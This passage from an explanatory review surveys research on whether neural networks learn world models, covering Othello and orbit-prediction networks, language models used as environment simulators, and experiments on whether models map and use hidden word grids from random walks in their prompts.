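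On the same tests, the copy of Othello-GPT trained on random games did well and kept playing legally after forced moves, while the copy trained on championship games failed immediately. In both domains, random training data gave a better world model than expert data, probably because experts leave most of the world unvisited. The team also tested some large language models of the time on puzzles about seating three people. GPT-4 solved every puzzle but scored only 0.21 on compression. When two sets of clues left the same seatings open, it often gave different answers about which further clues were possible.

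### Orbits without Newton

Kepler could predict a planet's position by fitting an ellipse to its path. Newton's law of gravitation described the force that produces the ellipse, and the law also applies to many other problems. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that predicts orbits had also learned the force behind them.

Researchers trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million sequences of positions from simulated solar systems. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation (R² > 0.9999). They then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on each planet, which should be easy for a network that already represents masses and distances. After training on 1% of the true forces in our solar system, it predicted the rest poorly. They next trained it on forces from 10,000 solar systems and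 had a program search for the formula that best described its answers. The search returned a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's law, F ∝ m₁m₂/r². One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which leaves out distance. The search found Newton's law every time for a comparison model that was given the true masses, positions and velocities.

They found something similar in Othello. When they fine-tuned networks trained on the game to output the board, the networks often got part of it wrong, but the wrong board frequently had the same legal moves as the true one. This is compatible with the success of the earlier probes, because a probe that gets 1.7% of squares wrong would get all 64 right on only about a third of boards, if its errors are independent. Training rewarded the networks only for choosing legal moves, which they can do without tracking the full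 board.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced much of the orbit result to the way the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each with its own token. The network therefore started training with no information about which bins were close together, and it never fully learned their order. Liu and colleagues instead used plain numbers, added noise to make the network robust to its own errors, and varied how many past positions it received. When it received 100, linear probes recovered the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998), but the force less well (about 0.9). With only two, the probes recovered the force almost perfectly (about 0.999) and the ellipse less well.

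So a network that predicts orbits without Newton's law can still have a world model, Kepler's. Such a network's weights hold a method for fitting ellipses, and its activations hold the particular planet's ellipse. The longer context also gave more accurate predictions, so training for accuracy alone would favour Kepler's model. But Liu and colleagues rely on probes, so their result doesn't establish that even the two-position network would use its force representation for a new task, which is what the original test was meant to check.

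The Othello, taxi and orbit networks were small, and nearly all were trained from scratch on a single kind of sequence. They show that next-token prediction can produce a world model that the network uses, and that a network can predict almost perfectly without having a coherent one. We can't infer from them how often either happens in a large model trained on varied text.

### When training should recover the hidden variables

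Theory gives some reason to expect varied training to help. In *When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?*, Zhang, Chen and Chen (2025) consider data that is an invertible function of hidden variables, each either +1 or −1. Many other sets of variables would fit the data equally well, so a perfect fit doesn't show which ones a network represents. They therefore assume that training is biased toward simple solutions, and they measure a function's complexity by its degree. Any function of these hidden variables can be written as a weighted sum of products of them, and its degree is the number of variables in the product with the most variables.

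Suppose z₁ records whether an expense claim exceeds £500 and z₂ records whether the head of department is away, each as +1 or −1. A network could store z₁ and z₂, or it could store z₁ and the product z₁z₂ and recover z₂ by multiplying them, since z₁ × z₁z₂ = z₂. The second scheme raises the degree of "Is the head away?" from one to two and lowers the degree of "Do the two facts match?" from two to one. If both questions are equally common, neither scheme is simpler overall. But people ask whether the head is away far more often than whether the two facts match, which favours storing z₁ and z₂.

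The theorem generalises this example. If a network's tasks tend even slightly to have low degree in the hidden variables, then as the number of tasks grows without limit, the simplest solution to all of them recovers every hidden variable, though their order and signs may change. A single task doesn't favour recovering the hidden variables, because a direct solution is never more complex than one that goes through them.

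Zhang and colleagues suggest that next-token prediction amounts to many tasks. On that view, training on the whole internet should push a model to represent hidden variables much more strongly than training only on orbits. But the theorem assumes that training finds exactly the simplest solution, and that the answer to some tasks is itself a hidden variable. Zhang and colleagues also prove that a model can learn the wrong variables if its architecture's basic operations suit the tasks badly. The orbit experiments illustrate this in practice, since the choice of tokens and the context length determined which physics the probes found.

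### Language models as simulators

The Othello, Manhattan and solar system experiments test only how a network represents a state or continues a sequence. Sutton asks for a transition model, which predicts the effects of actions. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) distinguishes a forward model of this kind, which gives p(next observation | history, action), from a policy, which gives p(action | history, task). Next-token prediction can train either, depending on what comes next in the text. In a recorded terminal session, for example, a person types a command and the computer prints the result, so a network that predicts the result is predicting what a machine will do rather than what a person would say.

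*From Word to World* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), published at the 2026 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, tested language models in five text environments. Given the history and an action, a model had to predict the environment's exact response. The study compared general models, given only a prompt, with small models fine-tuned on tens of thousands or more recorded interactions.

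| Environment | Claude Sonnet 4.5, no examples | Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 64.7% | 77.0% | 99.9% |
| SciWorld (science experiments) | 56.8% | 73.1% | 98.6% |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 17.7% | 49.1% | 70.6% |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 58.8% | 56.7% | 79.1% |
| StableToolBench (software tools) | 0% | 0% | 48.9% |

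Exact match is a harsh standard when the same fact can be worded in several ways. When the team counted shared words instead, the fine-tuned model scored 79% on StableToolBench. The near-perfect scores were partly due to the prompts, which in ALFWorld and SciWorld contained a full description of the starting state.

Small errors could still add up over many steps, so the team let agents complete tasks inside the simulator and replayed the same actions in the real environment. They divided the success rate on replay by the rate when the agents had worked in the real environment from the start. This ratio averaged 0.96 in ALFWorld, 0.91 in SciWorld and 0.92 in TextWorld, but 0.67 in WebShop, where the simulator has to invent search results. The ratio also depended on which agent was acting. In SciWorld, it was 0.49 for the weaker GPT-4o-mini when the simulator was trained only on the actions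 of GPT-4o. Training on the actions of four different agents raised this to 0.81, much as random walks had helped the taxi networks.

The predictions were good enough to help agents. In WebShop, a purchase ends the task, so agents simulated the purchase first and went ahead only if the simulator predicted success. With up to ten of these checks, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 29.4% to 34.9%.

In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (June 2026), Alibaba's Qwen Team took the same approach much further. They trained two models on more than 10 million recorded interactions in seven domains, including terminals, software engineering, web search and Android phones. Their test has 2,170 cases from real sessions, and another language model grades each prediction against what the environment returned. The larger model scored 58.71 out of 100, just ahead of GPT-5.4 at 58.25. The model it was built from scored 54.74,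 so most of the ability was there before this training. The smaller model gained more, rising from 47.73 to 56.39.

Some of what the model learns in training carries over to other domains. When the last training stage used only terminal sessions, scores also rose by 11.5 points in software engineering and 11.8 in web search. Agents can learn from the simulator too. After an agent practised in 4,000 simulated environments of a kind the simulator had not been trained on, its score rose from 65.4 to 69.7 on one benchmark of real tasks and from 47.9 to 55.0 on another.

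These results refute the claim that a language model can predict only what a person would say, at least for environments that respond in text. They don't show that imitating people is enough, because the best simulators were trained on records of actions and their consequences, which is close to the experience Sutton recommends, and the general models were trained on agent tasks as well as ordinary text. The results also don't show that a model can predict whether taking a certain job would make someone happy, which is Sutton's own example.

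His complaint about surprise also still applies, because a simulator in the weights describes environments as they were when someone recorded them. Web search was the hardest domain for every model the Qwen Team tested, with a best score of only 37.82, which they attribute partly to web content constantly changing. On WebShop, Li, Wang and colleagues raised GPT-4o's replay ratio from 0.56 to nearly 1 by starting the simulation with real search results. But the new information came in through the context window and did not change the weights. If the shop changed its checkout the next day, the simulator would keep predicting the old one in every session that contained no evidence of the change, however often it was wrong.

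## What happens inside a model as it reads about an unfamiliar world

Othello-GPT and the taxi networks learned about their worlds during training. To test whether a model can map a new world from its context window, experimenters need a world that no training text describes, and they need to know what a correct internal map of it would look like. A random walk among 16 ordinary words meets both conditions. Researchers have used it to watch a map form in a model's activations, but they disagree about whether the model uses that map.

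### Sixteen words on a hidden grid

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025, *ICLR*) placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "sand" and "math", at random on a four-by-four grid. Words next to each other horizontally or vertically count as neighbours. A program starts at one word and repeatedly steps to a random neighbour, writing down each word it lands on. The prompt is just this list, which might begin "apple bird milk sand sun plane opera". It has no instructions and doesn't mention a grid. The model then predicts the next word.

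The score is the total probability that the model gives to neighbours of the current word. A word has three neighbours on average, so random guessing among the 16 words would score about 19%. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with 32 layers, improved slowly as the walk got longer, then much faster beyond a certain length. On larger grids, the faster improvement began only with longer walks.

Park and colleagues also averaged each word's activations at layer 26 over its recent appearances, which gave 16 long lists of numbers, one per word. They used principal component analysis to find the two directions in which these lists differed most, and plotted the words along them. Early in the walk, the plot had no visible order, but after a long walk it looked like the hidden grid, with neighbours next to each other. In another version, the words were arranged in a ring, with "apple" and "orange"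 on opposite sides. The activations for these two words were close together at layer 6, as their ordinary meanings would suggest, but on opposite sides at layer 26, as in the ring.

To measure the match, the team used a quantity called Dirichlet energy:

E = Σᵢⱼ Aᵢⱼ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²

Here hᵢ is the average activation for word i, and Aᵢⱼ is 1 if words i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise. The energy is low when neighbours have similar activations. It would also be zero if all 16 words had identical activations, but then the plot would show a single point. The energy fell as the walk grew longer, reaching its minimum shortly before accuracy began to climb steeply. Park and colleagues concluded that the model first infers the structure of the graph and then uses it to predict. They suggested that the network in effect runs an optimisation that lowers the energy, much as others had proposed that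 it runs gradient descent on the examples in a prompt.

### Weekdays in a new order

Language models already have a strong arrangement for some words from training. Earlier research found, for example, that they represent the days of the week in a circle, in calendar order. Park and colleagues placed the days around a circle in a shuffled order and gave the model pairs of neighbouring days from it.

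The calendar circle stayed in the first two principal components, while the new circle appeared in the third and fourth. The model's predictions started in calendar order, quickly departed from it, and moved to the new order as examples accumulated, even though the calendar pattern was larger. The energy fell only in the third and fourth components.

This test is the closest to the office example, because the prompt contradicts what the model learned in training. The size of a pattern in the activations is evidently not a measure of how much the model relies on it. An assistant could keep a strong trace of approval by the head of department and still correctly answer "finance desk". Likewise, the large calendar circle doesn't mean the model failed to take in the new order.

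### Copying without a map

A model can do well at this task without a map, because two words that appear one after the other in the walk are always neighbours on the grid, so every word an induction circuit copies is a valid next step. Arditi (2026), in the ICLR Blogposts article *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, argues that Llama does the task this way. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, described the attention heads that make up such circuits.

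Each attention layer contains several attention heads, which move information between tokens in different ways. An induction circuit needs two kinds of head. Suppose "bird" follows "apple" early in the walk. A previous-token head copies information about "apple" into the activations at "bird", in effect labeling that position "came after apple". When "apple" appears again, an induction head matches it to that label and raises the probability of "bird". If "house" has also followed "apple", the circuit can divide the probability between "bird" and "house".

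Arditi scored all 1,024 attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B for both roles, set the output of the highest-scoring ones to zero, and reran the grid task.

| Heads removed | Accuracy on long walks | Grid in the activations |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.90 | clear |
| 32 random heads | about 0.85 | not reported |
| Top 4 induction heads | about 0.60 | not reported |
| Top 32 induction heads | about 0.40 | still there |
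| Top 2 previous-token heads | below 0.60 | not reported |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | about 0.30 | disrupted |

The most informative result came from removing the top 32 induction heads. The grid remained but accuracy fell by more than half, so a clear map in the activations isn't enough for good predictions. The map could still contribute something, since the remaining accuracy of 0.40 is about twice that of random guessing and accuracy kept rising as the walk continued. Removing the previous-token heads made accuracy level off, but it damaged both the copying and the grid, so we can't tell which of them the predictions depended on.

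Park and colleagues had considered copying and rejected it. They reasoned that a copier could name a valid neighbour as soon as it had seen the current word once. If each of n words is equally likely at every step, the chance of this after l steps is

1 − ((n − 1)/n)ˡ

For 16 words, the formula gives 96% after 50 steps. They tested a grid of 25 words and a ring of 50, and found that Llama's accuracy rose slowly and then rapidly, which fitted neither this curve nor one that required two sightings. But the formula assumes that a pair can be copied reliably after appearing once or twice. A real copying circuit may need many repetitions before it outweighs other influences on the prediction, and its accuracy would then also rise late. Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, reran the grid task in October with similar curves,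 but used them only to mark when copying first becomes possible.

The same study suggests that induction heads matter beyond word grids. When Kapl and colleagues removed them from models with up to three billion weights, the models learned less from worked examples and predicted the later parts of ordinary documents less well. Another kind of head, which represents the task that the examples demonstrate, also remained important.

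### How averaging draws the grid

If the model only copies, we still need to explain why its activations form a grid. Arditi proposes that the grid is a side effect of the previous-token heads. They add information about the preceding word to each word's activations, and in a random walk the preceding word is always a neighbour. Averaged over many appearances, each word's activations contain the word itself plus a blend of its neighbours:

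new eᵢ = eᵢ + average of eⱼ over the neighbours j of i

Take three words on a path, A–B–C, and give each a vector with a single 1 in it.

| Word | Before mixing | After mixing |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 0) |
| B | (0, 1, 0) | (½, 1, ½) |
| C | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 1) |

Before mixing, the squared distance between any two words is 2, so the vectors contain no information about the path. After mixing, the squared distance is 0.5 between A and B and between B and C, but still 2 between A and C. B is now halfway between A and C, so the three words lie on a straight line in the right order. The Dirichlet energy, which counts each pair of neighbours twice, has dropped from 8 to 2. Mixing produced these changes even though the calculation has no step that searches for a structure or minimises the energy.

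Arditi did the same with 16 random vectors of 4,096 numbers, the width of Llama's activations. After a single round of mixing, the first two principal components showed a clear four-by-four grid. The real activations also show signs of mixing. For example, when "math" came after "plane", its activations tended to lie between the averages for the two words, and when it came after "egg", they were closer to the average for "egg".

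The toy calculation leaves out the way a real attention head transforms the previous word's activations before adding them, and the way Llama repeats the process over many layers. It also doesn't explain why the grid becomes visible only much later, when mixing begins with the second word of the prompt. Yang, Tanaka and Hu (2025) offer a fuller account in *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations*. They assume that attention heads mostly average over a word's own earlier appearances, over its neighbours, or over all words, or attend to the first token. These patterns account for more than 70% of the attention connections they measured in real models. In their simplified transformer, each word's activations settle towards a stable value as the context grows, with an error at position k that shrinks in proportion to 1/√k. This gradual settling would help explain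 why the grid appears late.

Each further layer averages again. Differences that change sharply from one neighbour to the next shrink fastest, while gradual ones, such as the difference between the left and right sides of the grid, survive. Their predicted picture closely matches Llama's, and even shows the outer words slightly squeezed together, as they are in the model. It also explains why the energy falls but never reaches zero, since the gradual differences persist or grow. Yang and Tanaka co-wrote the original study, but Yang and colleagues now argue that the falling energy results from this averaging and does not explain why the grid forms. They agree with Arditi on that point.

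The researchers also tested a prediction of the theory by making 1% of the steps jump to a random word. With enough context, Llama stopped predicting such jumps. This shows that the model doesn't reproduce everything it reads, but a copier that favours frequent pairs would also leave out the jumps, because each true neighbour follows a given word hundreds of times as often as any particular stray word does.

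### Moving and removing the map

Even if the grid is a by-product, the model may still use it. Park and colleagues tested this with an intervention like the earlier ones on Othello-GPT's board, which they report in an appendix. They took the activations for the last word of a walk and reset the first two principal components to the values typical of a different word. If these components act as coordinates, the model should then predict neighbours of that different word. Its top prediction was one of those neighbours 57% of the time, compared with 17% with no change and 16% with a random vector. Resetting three components raised the figure to 68%. The researchers described the test as rudimentary and concluded only that the components have some causal role.

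Ransome (2026), in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, removed the map. He kept the 16 words in the same places, ran ten different walks, and found three directions that captured 93% of the variation among the resulting grid pictures. Deleting these directions from the activations lowered accuracy from 89.4% to 69.5%, while deleting three random directions left it almost unchanged, at 89.7%. Removing 32 "copy heads" instead lowered accuracy to 28%. Removing the heads and the three directions together lowered it to 20%, barely above chance.

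Ransome concludes that the geometry is a large part of how the copying heads work, and presents this as a correction to Arditi. But he misreports one of Arditi's findings. Arditi found that the grid survived the removal of induction heads and broke when previous-token heads were removed, whereas Ransome writes that removing the induction heads destroyed both performance and geometry. Ransome's copy heads were probably previous-token heads, because the model's accuracy after he removed 32 of them (28%) is close to Arditi's figure for previous-token heads (about 30%) and well below the one for induction heads (about 40%). The two sets of results are then easy to reconcile. Previous-token heads put information about neighbours into the activations, later heads use that information to copy, and the same information makes the averages look like a grid.

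Neither intervention shows that the model uses the grid as a map. By construction, the directions that show the grid are also the ones that best distinguish the 16 words. Changing them may make the rest of the network process "apple" more like "sand", and an induction circuit would then retrieve the words that followed "sand". Three random directions out of 4,096 are a weak comparison because changing them hardly affects the differences between the words. A better comparison would delete directions that separate the words equally well but don't show the grid.

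Ransome's comparison of different walks also suggests that Llama has no fixed place where it stores such maps. The grid appeared in nearly the same directions each time when the words and their positions stayed the same, but in almost unrelated directions when he shuffled the positions of the same 16 words. Mixing would produce this result, because shuffling changes which neighbours are blended into each word.

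### Two graphs at once

In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two explanations by giving Llama-3.1-8B a prompt that contained walks on two graphs, the four-by-four grid and a ring of 16 words. The prompt switched between the graphs in segments of 100 tokens, and the team varied how much of it came from each. They concluded that the model both infers the structure and copies word pairs from the prompt.

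Part of their case is that the model needed more context for the grid than for the ring. They fitted a version of the Bayesian account in which the model needs more context to adopt a hypothesis that takes longer to describe. The grid has 24 links and takes 96 bits to describe, while the ring has 16 links and takes 64. In their view, a copying circuit would treat the two graphs alike. But the grid also has more pairs to copy. A walk of 480 steps crosses each link in each direction about ten times on the grid and 15 times on the ring. A circuit whose predictions get stronger with repetition would therefore also take longer on the grid.

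Their measure of energy doesn't support the geometric reading either. It divides the Dirichlet energy by the overall spread of the activations, so a lower value again means that neighbours are closer together. The value should fall as the ring emerges, but it rose from 0.785 after 200 tokens to 0.828 after 1,400. The second figure has an uncertainty of 0.076, so the safest conclusion is that there was no detectable change. Unrelated random vectors on a ring of 16 would score about 1.07, which suggests that some structure was present at both lengths. These numbers don't support the claim by Kowalyshyn and colleagues that the geometry and the behaviour "move together", although their pictures of the ring may do so.

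Their most interesting observation comes from prompts that were half grid and half ring, with the same 16 words in both. The activations showed both graphs, each in its own set of directions at right angles to the other. They argue that copying would have produced one blurred mixture of the two. A small example shows that this doesn't follow. Take four words, and let one graph link A to B and C to D, while the other links A to C and B to D. Start again with a single 1 in each vector, and add to each word half of its partner in each graph:

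A = (1, ½, ½, 0)  B = (½, 1, 0, ½)  C = (½, 0, 1, ½)  D = (0, ½, ½, 1)

Along the direction (½, ½, −½, −½), A and B are both at ½ and C and D are both at −½, so this direction groups the partners in the first graph. Along (½, −½, ½, −½), A and C are at ½ and B and D are at −½, which groups the partners in the second. These two directions are at right angles and account for all the differences among the four words. A single blended average therefore represents the two graphs separately.

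This works neatly because the example is small and symmetrical. A simulation like Arditi's, with the actual grid and ring, would show whether mixing also reproduces the published pictures. The theory of Yang and colleagues makes that result plausible, because a walk on two overlapping graphs can have gradual patterns that come from each graph. Until someone runs that simulation, two separate subspaces are weak evidence that the model has inferred two structures.

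### Links the model has not seen

The best way to rule out copying is to test a link that never appeared in the prompt. Kowalyshyn and colleagues report such a test, using 200 pairs of prompts that ended in the same word, with one prompt in each pair from each graph. They ran the model on one prompt and replaced the activations at its final word with those from the other. Doing this at layer 16 moved the predictions 60% of the way towards the other graph, and doing it at layer 30 moved them 99% of the way. By layer 26, the replacement also made the model favour neighbours whose link to the final word had never appeared in the prompt it was reading.

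But those links were missing only from the prompt that received the activations. The replacement activations came from a 1,400-token prompt generated on the other graph, where the model had probably seen those links many times. If that prompt was a walk on the grid, each move would have appeared about 29 times. An induction circuit could have retrieved the right words there, and the transplant would have copied its answer into the other prompt. At layer 30 of 32, the activations are close to a finished prediction. The experiment shows that late activations determine the output, but it gives no evidence that the model inferred a link it hadn't read.

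They also computed the average difference between activations on the grid and on the ring, and added five times this difference to the activations on new ring prompts. This moved predictions 45% of the way towards the grid, while random and mislabelled differences barely moved them. The result is better evidence of a general signal for which graph the prompt describes, but links missing from the prompt were much harder to shift. If the words kept their places across prompts, part of the effect could simply come from adding a general preference for the words in the middle of the grid. Those words have four neighbours each and so come up often, whereas all the words on the ring come up equally often.

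Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, ran a stronger test on Google's Gemma-2-27B. Each of the 16 positions on their hidden grid stood for four words. A program walked between positions and wrote down one of the four words at random at each one. The team left some pairs of words from neighbouring positions out of the prompt, then tested the model on those pairs. The model still favoured words from neighbouring positions. This preference was 0.78 standard deviations weaker than for pairs it had seen, but 2.2 standard deviations stronger than near the start of a walk.

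This is the best evidence in these studies that a model can go beyond the pairs in its prompt, because copying exact pairs can't produce it. However, the four words at each position were similar in meaning, such as animals at one position and food at another. If the walk has shown "cat" followed by "bread", but never "dog" followed by "bread", an induction head that matches words approximately could still predict "bread" after "dog" because "dog" is similar to "cat". The model's success would then depend partly on categories it learned in training. Putting four unrelated words at each position would remove that help.

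A simpler experiment in the same study used a grid of 36 words and tested the model on five-word sequences that were new to it. Including the test sequence once earlier in the prompt made almost no difference, which Hosseini and colleagues took as a sign that the model wasn't relying on copying alone. But the word pairs within those sequences weren't new. In a walk of 1,024 steps on this grid, each move from one word to a neighboring word appears between eight and nine times on average, so one more appearance would hardly help a circuit that copies pairs.

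Copying circuits can also do more than repeat pairs. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) describes induction heads that work with a second group of heads, which match longer stretches of preceding text. This lets an induction head predict different successors for the same word in different contexts. If the office emails show that large claims go to finance and small ones to the head of department, such a circuit might correctly predict where a new claim goes. This makes copying harder to distinguish from modelling, and a test with unseen links has to rule out this more capable kind of copying too.

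What happens inside the model may also depend on the form of the task. Hosseini and colleagues found that the path of activations from one word to the next became straighter as a random walk grew longer and predictions improved. In prompts made of questions and answers, the path through the answers did not consistently straighten, even where the model answered correctly. Findings about random walks may therefore not carry over to a model that is reading a memo. Hosseini and colleagues did not intervene on the activations, so they can't say whether the straightening helps.

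### The limits of a random walk

After a long enough walk, every valid next word has already followed the current word somewhere in the prompt, so a model can predict a valid next word either by using a map or by copying. The basic design tests only that prediction, so it can't distinguish between the two.

The grid also fits poorly with Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's condition that a learned world model can't be read just as simply from the input. A linear calculation can turn a table of which words followed which into a picture of the grid, so the activations contain something closer to a running summary of the text than to something the model had to work out. The four-word version comes closer to meeting the condition, since the missing links have to come from somewhere else.

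The experiments show that a model with fixed weights can arrange its activations according to relations that exist only in the prompt, and that its predictions can follow those relations even when training strongly favors a different prediction. The interventions make it likely that the predictions partly depend on those activations. This is more than one would expect from Sutton's picture of mimicry, but the walks only required the model to continue the text.

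A better test of an in-context world model would ask which word lies two steps to the right of "apple", because no pair in the walk contains the answer. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) found that models make little use of the grid on such questions. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) found that they use it more after seeing worked examples from other grids, although the grid is no easier to read from their activations.

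## Tests of whether a model can use what it has inferred from its context

In 2026, two research groups showed models random walks on hidden grids and asked questions whose answers did not appear directly in the walks. Open models mostly failed at first, even though the grid was visible in their activations.

### Information, format and use

Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, separate four things people may mean when they say a brain or a network represents something. An internal state may carry information about the world, that information may be useful for the system's goals, it may be in a format the rest of the system can process, and the rest of the system may actually use it. The texture of a maze's walls is useful to a rat looking for a place to climb out, but not to one looking for food. The retina's signals contain enough information to identify an object,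 but the brain has to process them further before the object's identity is easy to read.

A linear probe tests only whether information is present in an easily readable format. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) cites studies in which networks encoded linguistic properties their task didn't require, and in which a probe's accuracy on a property didn't track how much that property mattered to the output. Lepori and colleagues therefore call a representation "deployable" in a context if it helps cause the model's response there, and "flexibly deployable" if it also does this outside the context that produced it. By this standard, a representation of a grid is not an in-context world model if it only helps the model continue the walk it was inferred from.

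Even on a task much simpler than the grid, a model can encode the right answer and still give a wrong one. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) gave models prompts that assign tasks to several people or things, followed by distracting text and a question about one of the assignments. When the open model gpt-oss-20B answered wrongly, a probe still found the right assignment 73% of the time. In a smaller model, Pythia-1.4B, they shifted the activations towards the probe's answer whenever it differed from the model's, which raised accuracy from 32% to 75%.

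Information that is "encoded but not used" may still reach a model's output, but with too little effect on the scores to change the answer. Suppose a network always gives answer 0 a score of 0, and gives answer 1 a score of −2 when 0 is right and −1 when 1 is right. It will always choose 0, but its score for answer 1 still reveals which answer is right. Ravulapalli and Chadha looked for a loss of information between the final activations and the answer scores in the fully trained Pythia model, and detected none. On the model's wrong answers, a decoder trained on the activations did not detectably outperform one trained on the scores.

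*Claim Laundering* (2026) reports a similar gap in models that judge whether an agent's action has worked. On phone tasks, where the evidence of failure is buried in long screen descriptions, probes of the models' activations ranked the two outcomes correctly 77–80% of the time, compared with 59% for a classifier that saw only the text. When a record included a claim about the outcome, the models' own scores were right 51–61% of the time (50% is chance). An office assistant with this fault might repeat a log entry of "submitted" even though its activations contain evidence that the form was rejected.

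### Answering at once and after a delay

Lepori and colleagues tested four open models, OLMo-2-13B and three sizes of Google's Gemma 3. They arranged 16 or 25 words in a grid or a line, then showed the models random pairs of neighbouring words. As in the work of Park and colleagues, the activations came to reflect the hidden layout.

They then changed where the walk appeared in the prompt. In one version, it was part of the model's own half-written reply, which the model could continue. In the other, it was in the user's message, so the model had to begin a reply before naming the next word. The models reliably named a valid neighbour in the first version but struggled in the second, even though only a few formatting tokens separated the walk from the answer.

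The layout was as clear in the second version as in the first, or slightly clearer, so a worse map can't explain the difference. Extending the walk to 1,500 words didn't help. Lepori and colleagues conclude that the representations are largely inert.

Arditi's view that models continue these walks by copying could also explain the result. When the model continues the walk directly, an induction circuit can look up what followed the last word earlier in the text. After the delay, the current token is a formatting marker, so the circuit has nothing useful to look up unless the model first retrieves that last word. If models do copy, they may never have used the grid, even during the walk.

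### Two steps across a hidden grid

Lepori and colleagues call their second test adaptive world modelling. After the walk, the prompt lists pairs of words that follow an unstated rule, such as "two steps down". It then gives a new word, and the model has to supply its partner. The rule has to come from examples because "down" has no fixed meaning. The walk would look the same if someone rotated the grid.

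A prompt that Matsutani and colleagues published for their version of the task shows how it works. The walk has 48 words and begins "plum, tomato, plum, prune". Its moves fit this grid:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | prune | plum | tomato | (not visited) |
| Row 2 | pear | berry | cucumber | banana |
| Row 3 | lemon | lime | cherry | fig |
| Row 4 | peach | citrus | apple | strawberry |

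Six examples follow, including lime → fig and peach → apple, which show that the rule is "two steps right". The new word is "pear", and the correct answer is "cucumber". But "pear" appears only once in the walk, between two mentions of "lemon", and the shortest route from "pear" to "cucumber" using only moves in the walk takes six steps, through lemon, peach, citrus, lime and berry. A model with a usable map could find the answer, but not by copying pairs from the walk.

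The open models did poorly. Their best results were about 40% on the four-by-four grid, for both one-step and two-step rules, and shortcuts could produce much of that accuracy without a map. With a one-step rule, a model that picks any neighbour it saw in the walk will be right 52–53% of the time on lines and 31–33% on grids. With the two-step rule, the four-by-four grid has only eight valid pairs, and no word appears in two of them. The prompt gives six pairs as examples, which together with the new word use up 13 of the 16 words. A model that guesses among the remaining three will be right a third of the time.

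Lepori and colleagues checked several other explanations for the failure.

| Possible explanation | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The models can't learn the rule from a few examples | Give every word's coordinates in the prompt | Much better, with some models above 75% on the four-by-four grid |
| The walk is too short | Use 1,500 words (largest Gemma model) | No improvement |
| The models don't connect the examples with the walk | Show three solved rounds on the same grid first | Still poor |
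| The task is in the wrong part of the prompt | Put everything in the user's message (largest Gemma model) | About as poor |

In the first check, the models could often apply the rule when they had the layout in writing, so their main difficulty was carrying the layout over from the walk to the task. Their activations support this. The grid, as measured by Dirichlet energy, was less clear in the activations for words in the examples than for the same words in the walk.

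### Models that reason in writing

Some models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, which might make up for an inability to use a map encoded in their activations. Lepori and colleagues tested four such models from 2025: GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Several did much better than the open models on lines, but accuracy fell sharply on grids.

Lines are easier to work out through written reasoning because a model can join the pair A–B to the pair B–C and so on until it has listed all the words in order. A grid is harder because two steps can go straight on or turn a corner. A long walk still contains enough information to distinguish these cases, since diagonally adjacent words share two neighbours, whereas words two steps apart in a straight line share only one. A patient person could use this difference to reconstruct the whole grid with pencil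 and paper.

The two Gemini models scored almost perfectly when the prompt gave the coordinates, so they had no trouble with the rule. When researchers asked the models to describe the structure behind a walk, the models usually, but not always, mentioned a grid of the right size. This test was lenient because the models didn't have to put any word in the right place. Accuracy rose, but not to 100%, when the prompt gave the size of the grid and explained that the examples matched positions to positions.

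Written reasoning also didn't help consistently. Limiting it to 128 tokens tended to make Gemini 2.5 Pro worse, but removing it often made Gemini 2.5 Flash better. Lepori and colleagues speculate that Flash then relied on its activations instead of faulty written steps.

### Demonstrations from other worlds

In September 2026, Matsutani and colleagues put solved problems, or demonstrations, before the question. Each had its own arrangement of words, walk, examples and answer, so the model could not reuse an answer. They tested up to 32 demonstrations on five kinds of graph, including a triangular grid and one whose edges wrap around. Accuracy rose in all nine models. In the three Qwen3 models, it rose even when every demonstration used a different kind of graph from the question.

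The demonstrations didn't make the map clearer. In Qwen3-4B, a probe at a middle layer ranked a pair of neighbours above a pair of non-neighbours about 78% of the time without demonstrations, and 76% with 16. But the map moved to different directions in the activations. On a scale from 0 (at right angles) to 1 (identical), the overlap at the last layer between the directions with no demonstrations and those with 16 was only 0.19, while the overlap between 16 and 32 was 0.88.

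This resembles the network that Li, Viégas and Wattenberg imagined, whose activations hold a perfect world model in one half while later layers read only the other half. Demonstrations may move the map to where later layers can read it. In Baker and colleagues' terms, the demonstrations would change the format but not the information.

To test whether the models also used the map more, Matsutani and colleagues took the models' representations of the words in the walk and deleted the directions that carried the grid. They repeated this 20 times with newly trained probes, and compared the damage with that from deleting the same number of random directions of the same size. The figures below are for the four-by-four grid and show the average fall in the probability of the correct answer, converted from log probabilities.

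| Model | No demonstrations, grid deleted | No demonstrations, random deletion | 16 demonstrations, grid deleted | 16 demonstrations, random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 11% | 20% | 10% | 5% |
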